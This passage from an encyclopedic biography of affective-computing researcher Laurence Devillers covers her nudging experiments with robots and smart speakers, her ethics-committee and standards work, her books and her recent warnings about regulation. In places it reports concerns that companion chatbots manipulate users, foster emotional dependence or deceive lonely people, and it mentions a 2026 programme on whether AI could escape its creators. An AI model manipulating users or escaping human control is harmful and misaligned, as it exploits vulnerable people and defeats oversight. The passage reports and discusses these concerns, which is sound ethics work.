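| Who spoke | Change after favourable argument | Change after unfavourable argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | +0.67 | +0.14 | 0.53 |
| Smart speaker | +0.57 | −0.07 | 0.64 |
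| Robot | +0.42 | −0.25 | 0.67 |

The three gaps are close together, which fits the researchers' early conclusion that a machine can influence people as much as a human can. But the six groups averaged eight people each, so the margins of error on the gaps run from about 0.7 to 1.4 points. The machines could have had no effect or twice the human's. Even with all three speakers pooled, the gap for electric cars is 0.55 points with a margin of error of about 0.6. Some results also moved in the opposite direction to the speaker's argument. When the woman argued against homemade cleaning products, willingness to make them rose by one point.

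Kalashnikova and colleagues described their detailed results as tendencies and planned more recordings. A larger sample would not show how much of the change in answers came from the arguments, however. Nobody answered the questions twice without hearing an argument, so some of the change may come from being asked again. The arguments were also unusual nudges. Unlike automatic enrolment, which works because people do not stop to think about it, a remark about battery metals invites them to think. The researchers acknowledged this and suggested testing less deliberate forms of influence. They also saw an ethical difference, since an appeal to reflection leaves people freer to decide.

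Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024), in *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, analysed the larger collection, which had 16 hours of audio, or roughly 64 conversations if each session lasted 15 minutes. People changed their opinions on more questions when they talked with a human than with a device, even when the human argued against mainstream ideas. This measure counts how many answers changed, not by how much, but the result weakens the 2022 claim of equal influence. The researchers also found that speakers' emotional states correlated with how easily they were influenced. The emotion may have made people easier to persuade, or the conversation may have produced both.

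The children in 2019 followed machines more than they followed adults, the first group of adults seemed to respond similarly to machines and people, and in the larger collection the human had more influence. These findings may all be correct, since the school experiment tested children's choices in a game about social preferences, while the adults gave opinions on habits that many of them had already considered. The findings do not support a general ranking of machines and people as persuaders.

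In a related study of 71 native French speakers, Kalashnikova, Hutin and colleagues (2023) found that people spoke faster, used longer utterances and hesitated more with a human than with either the robot or the smart speaker. Speech to the two machines did not differ significantly. On these measures, Pepper's head, arms and face apparently did little to make people talk to it as they would to a person.

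### Doctoral students

Two theses came out of the nudge research. Ali Mehenni (2023), in *Nudges in human-machine interaction*, worked on an agent that could adapt its nudges to the individual. The plan for Kalashnikova's (2024) *Towards detection of nudges in Human-Human and Human-Machine interactions* was to recognise nudges automatically from how two speakers adapt to each other in words, tone and emotion.

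Devillers certainly supervised Tahon, as well as Deschamps-Berger, who worked on the emergency calls. For other students the evidence is indirect. VIAF links her name to theses on humour between people and robots, laughter and attention in older people, stress, and the voices of dependent people. These match the subjects of her papers with Lucile Bechade, Fan Yang, Mariette Soury and Chastagnol. *Deep learning applied to speech emotion recognition* (Etienne, 2019) likewise followed a paper that Caroline Etienne and Devillers had published the year before. But VIAF also links her to a thesis on consumer protection in European AI law and another on the early detection of Parkinson's disease, for which she may only have sat on the jury, so its list can't be used to count the doctorates she supervised.

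## Ethics committees, standards, books and honours, 2016 to 2026

### The turn to ethics

Devillers told Sorbonne University that she had turned to ethics in 2016 because anyone who can profile people by their emotions and behaviour can also influence them. For example, software that detects anxiety in a caller's voice could help an emergency operator respond, but a seller could use it to find the moment when a customer is least likely to refuse.

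She did not want to abandon the technology, which she considers "incredibly beneficial" for people who are depressed or losing their autonomy. But a device that calls its owner by first name and claims to love them has a strong power to manipulate, and she wanted safeguards to keep designers from going too far. A teaching document from DANE Nancy-Metz, a regional office for digital education, quotes her on two bad responses to such machines, the laziness of letting "friendly" machines choose for us and a feeling of inferiority towards technology that calculates faster and holds more information than we do. The technology is all the more impressive because few people understand how it works.

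Devillers also objects to the gender imbalance among AI designers and in the machines they design. By her estimate, men make up four-fifths of the people who program and design AI, while the same proportion of their products present themselves as women in name, voice and body. She gives no source for either figure, so both are best read as rough estimates.

At the time she said, "I'm not looking to regulate but to lay the foundations for good practices", but by 2025 she was asking for stricter laws.

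### The case for affective computing, and an objection

Devillers gave a scholarly account of her position in *Ethical Considerations on Affective Computing* (Devillers and Cowie, 2023), an overview for the *Proceedings of the IEEE*. Roddy Cowie had coordinated the HUMAINE network. They argue that affective computing could do enough good that the field has a "duty to try". It could make machines less stressful to use, help diagnose and treat emotional disorders, improve tutoring software and reduce isolation.

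But Devillers and Cowie caution that a system will often act on an inaccurate estimate of what someone feels, particularly for certain groups, a problem Tahon had encountered with children's voices. They also warn that machines can arouse pleasant feelings with little basis in reality, that engaging systems can become addictive and manipulative, and that the technology gives dangerous power to those who control it.

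Cowie's earlier chapter, *Ethical issues in affective computing*, listed several principles for the field, including increasing positive feeling, avoiding deception and respecting autonomy. These principles can conflict. A companion robot that tells a lonely person it has missed them may increase positive feeling but also deceive them. Devillers and Cowie offer no formula for such cases and leave the response to society as a whole, not only to researchers.

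Katirai (2023), in *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, reviewed the literature and concluded, more pessimistically, that the ethical problems may be insurmountable. The review covers the whole field, and neither it nor Devillers's paper with Cowie is a reply to the other, but they differ on what follows from the limits of emotion recognition. If software cannot reliably recognise what people feel, many of the promised benefits disappear while the risks remain, and good design may not be enough to make the technology acceptable.

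The answer probably depends on the use. Labels like those in CEMO, which record only how a voice sounds to listeners, may be enough for a display that alerts an emergency agent when a caller sounds frightened, because the agent can ask the caller. They would not be enough for software that judges whether a job applicant is sincere.

### CERNA and the ethics of robotics

Devillers joined CERNA, her first ethics committee, in 2017, according to Sorbonne University. CERNA was the research ethics commission of Allistene, an alliance that the CNRS, the computer science institute Inria and four other organisations founded in 2009 to coordinate French digital research. CERNA wrote general recommendations for scientists and their employers, and wanted each institution to set up its own committee to handle individual cases.

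CERNA's *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014), the commission's first report, covered much of Devillers's subject before she joined. The commission's members thought new ethical rules would soon be out of date, because people use robots in ways nobody foresees, so they preferred to make ethics part of researchers' everyday work. One set of recommendations concerns robots that imitate living things and interact emotionally with people. It covers whether the imitation serves the robot's purpose, how to maintain a clear distinction between living beings and artefacts, and how to study the effects on users, and it includes a separate recommendation on children. Another recommendation covers a robot's influence on its operator's behaviour.

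Some biographies credit Devillers as a co-author of this report. Its list of CERNA members does not include her, but the robotics working group had a separate list, so she may have contributed without belonging to the commission. The 2014 members included Joseph Mariani, the former director of LIMSI, and two people she later worked with: Alexei Grinbaum, a physicist and philosopher at the atomic energy commission CEA, and Gilles Dowek, a computer scientist at Inria.

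### A standard for machines that nudge

In the same year, Devillers became the first chair of an international IEEE group on nudging by machines. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers that also writes technical standards. The project form, IEEE's *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2017), lists the project as P7008, approved on 15 June 2017.

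Intellectual Property Watch (2017) published the group's definition of nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions designed to influence human behavior or emotions". This is wider than economists' idea of a nudge because it also covers open arguments, like those in the later HUMAAINE experiments. Members of the group have discussed software that detects gendered nouns and nudges writers towards less stereotyped language, and robots that encourage people to keep their distance during an epidemic.

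The group first planned to develop design methods that agreed with "worldwide ethics and moral theories", but no engineer could test a product against those theories. The present version, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, is more practical. It sets out processes for designing, monitoring and evaluating systems that influence people subtly. It also requires organisations to produce evidence that they have taken adequate steps against harm, and an outside auditor could at least check whether that evidence exists.

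P7008 is still not a published standard. Its original authorisation ran only to the end of 2021, so the IEEE must have extended it. Sean Dougherty now chairs the group, and the IEEE gives no date for the change. Devillers partly blames industry for the slow progress on standards in general. In DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), an interview at a conference in Marseille, she said that few companies took an interest in standards, even though they need them to certify that their products comply with the law.

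### The national opinion on chatbots

The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 48* (2018) records that Devillers appeared on 25 October 2018 before the members preparing a revision of the bioethics law. In July 2019, the prime minister asked CCNE, whose field was medicine and the life sciences, to examine digital technology as well, in three areas, namely medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and conversational agents (chatbots).

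This led to the creation of CNPEN, the national pilot committee for digital ethics, in December 2019. According to CNPEN's *Les enjeux éthiques des agents conversationnels* (2020), the committee had 27 members, including digital specialists, philosophers, doctors and lawyers, and its work on chatbots continued what CERNA had begun. It asked the public for contributions and received about a hundred. Some respondents wrote about chatbots almost as people, while others saw them as harmless tools, but they agreed that the ethics depended on what a chatbot was for and who was using it.

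Devillers and Grinbaum were the co-rapporteurs of CNPEN's opinion *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), responsible for presenting the committee's work, as the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The members present adopted it unanimously on 15 September 2021. The opinion starts from the observation that people spontaneously attribute thoughts, desires and a gender to anything that speaks to them. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA produced this effect in 1966 by playing a psychotherapist and reusing the patient's own words. Modern chatbots are far more fluent and can change what a user believes, even though they have no lived experience behind their words and cannot take responsibility for them.

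The committee concluded that responsibility must stay with people. It named the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data and tunes the learning, and the manufacturer who puts the product on the market. How responsibility is divided among them depends on the case. A user who deliberately misuses a chatbot bears some of the blame, but most users know little about how the systems work, and marketing often exaggerates what the systems can do.

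From this the committee drew 13 recommendations on use, 10 design principles and 11 research questions. The issues of use include:

- the status and identity of chatbots, and how people treat them
- manipulation and the protection of vulnerable people
- chatbots at work
- "deadbots", which imitate the speech or writing of someone who has died
- long-term effects on users and society

The design issues are bias, transparency, evaluation, building ethics in from the start, and affective interaction, which was Devillers's own field. In its non-binding opinion, the committee asked computer scientists to question their methods and evaluate their chatbots ethically, and manufacturers to support work on the problems their products raise. It asked public authorities to fund more training, assess short-term effects, and enable large experiments to study long-term effects. For healthcare, Grinbaum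 called for a "human guarantee", and Devillers warned that biased systems could amplify discrimination.

The opinion came out a year before ChatGPT. Most chatbots at the time still followed strategies their developers had fixed in advance, but the committee described GPT-3 and other large language models and expected them to bring new problems. The committee asked for the ethical work to continue over the next three to five years, and CNPEN (2023) returned to the subject in its seventh opinion, on generative AI. A reading list by Parlier and Lafont (2026) gives CNPEN's opinions under the name of CCNEN, a national consultative committee for digital ethics.

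Official interest in attachment to chatbots has since grown. France's council for AI and digital affairs (CIANum) set up a commission on generative AI and vulnerability. CNRS's *IA : tous vulnérables* reports that nearly half of the French population now regularly uses generative AI. In the commission's report, CIANum treats emotional attachment to AI as a one-sided projection, close to the mechanism CNPEN had described, and includes a section on AI toys.

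### The Global Partnership on AI and AFNOR

Sorbonne University says that Devillers took part in work on the future of work at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative that France and Canada launched with other countries in 2020. The university gives no dates for her involvement and doesn't link her to any particular report.

As well as the IEEE project, she has worked on nudging at AFNOR, the French standards organisation. Futuribles, a Paris think tank, lists her as co-chair of an ad hoc expert group on ethics and nudging within AFNOR's national commission on AI, but does not say when she started, whether she still co-chairs the group or what it has produced.

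### Schools, books and the stage

Devillers is president of the Fondation Blaise Pascal, which supports public outreach in mathematics and computer science. The foundation has created short teaching modules on ethics and digital technology that explain harassment, how products capture attention or attachment, and what it means when "the computer does my homework". In 2025 she told DirectIndustry that the foundation was struggling to get the education ministry to adopt the modules. She wants children to learn about manipulation before adulthood so they can choose freely, and thinks online courses are not enough to train their teachers.

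Polytechnique Insights credits her with four books for general readers:

- *Des robots et des hommes* ("Of robots and men", Plon, 2017)
- *Les robots « émotionnels »* ("'Emotional' robots", L'Observatoire, 2020)
- *IA, ange ou démon ?* ("AI, angel or demon?", Cerf, 2025)
- a book on living with AI (Denoël, 2026)

The laboratory's publication records also list *Intelligence artificielle* (Flammarion, 2018) under the names Bilal and Devillers. Enki Bilal is a comics artist and film director.

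She also wrote a play, *Qui a hacké Garoutzia ?* ("Who hacked Garoutzia?"), with Dowek and another computer scientist, Serge Abiteboul. It opened in Avignon in 2023, then ran in Paris in 2023 and 2024.

### Honours and present posts

The International Speech Communication Association named Devillers a Distinguished Lecturer for 2017 and 2018. She became a knight of the Legion of Honour in the honours list of 1 January 2020. Polytechnique Insights dates the honour to 2019 and Sorbonne University dates it to 2020, probably because the government signed the decrees for that list on 31 December 2019. The mathematician Cédric Villani presented her with the medal at the Collège des Bernardins in April 2022. Polytechnique Insights lists her as an officer of the Order of Merit from 2026.

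Her university post, her place at the laboratory and her foundation presidency are all well documented. LISN's page for her lists the university post and the presidency. Her committee roles are less clear, and Polytechnique Insights says only that she "has served" on several.

| Role | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Professor of artificial intelligence, Sorbonne Université | Current |
| Researcher, LISN | Current |
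| Head of the HUMAAINE chair | Current title |
| President, Fondation Blaise Pascal | Current |
| Chair, IEEE P7008 working group | Past |
| Member, CERNA | No evidence of current membership |
| Member, CNPEN | Past; no evidence that she sits on CCNEN |
| Participant, Global Partnership on AI | Unconfirmed |
| Co-chair, AFNOR group on ethics and nudging | Unconfirmed |

### From manipulation to loss of control

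By November 2025, Devillers was criticising the law as well as discussing good practice. She told DirectIndustry that the European Union's AI Act had been too lenient in placing chatbots in a moderate-risk category. She said that children had killed themselves after using such systems and other users had become emotionally dependent, while the Act did little more than ban subliminal manipulation. In fact, the Act also bans deliberately deceptive techniques and the exploitation of age or disability where they are likely to cause significant harm. But deception or exploitation is difficult to prove when a user becomes attached to a chatbot that is simply agreeable. Devillers preferred a new Californian law on companion chatbots, which she said requires their makers to prevent emotional dependence.

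She was much less worried about superintelligence, which she dismissed as marketing by companies that had invested too much to turn back. She argued that large language models were reaching saturation because they process text without understanding the world. She said they would stay "reactive" and unable to produce a plan of action. She put more hope in other designs, such as Yann LeCun's JEPA, which she described as predicting the next action instead of the next word.

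Her forecast about planning was wrong. By December 2026, AI agents built on language models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Their success does not settle her other point, that a chatbot can echo a desperate person's words convincingly without understanding their state of mind. She had also complained that developers relied on familiar benchmarks and rarely evaluated their systems in real interactions with people, where such a failure would show.

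On 4 December 2026 she gave an interview to Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel. Jourdin (2026) used her warning as the title, *« Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs »* ("Without safeguards, we are heading for major risks"). The programme covered whether AI could escape its creators, whether machines would become more intelligent than humans, and who would hold power in a world dominated by AI.

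These questions go well beyond a robot that flatters its owner. Devillers had already raised the one about power in 2023, when she and Cowie warned about those who control affective technology. Loss of control is a newer subject for her, and unexpected after her remarks about superintelligence a year earlier. The two positions are compatible, because a system can cause serious harm outside human control without being more intelligent than people. But the questions came from the programme, and her published warning does not specify which risks she meant. The interview shows that she now discusses loss of control in public, but not that she has changed her mind about superintelligence.
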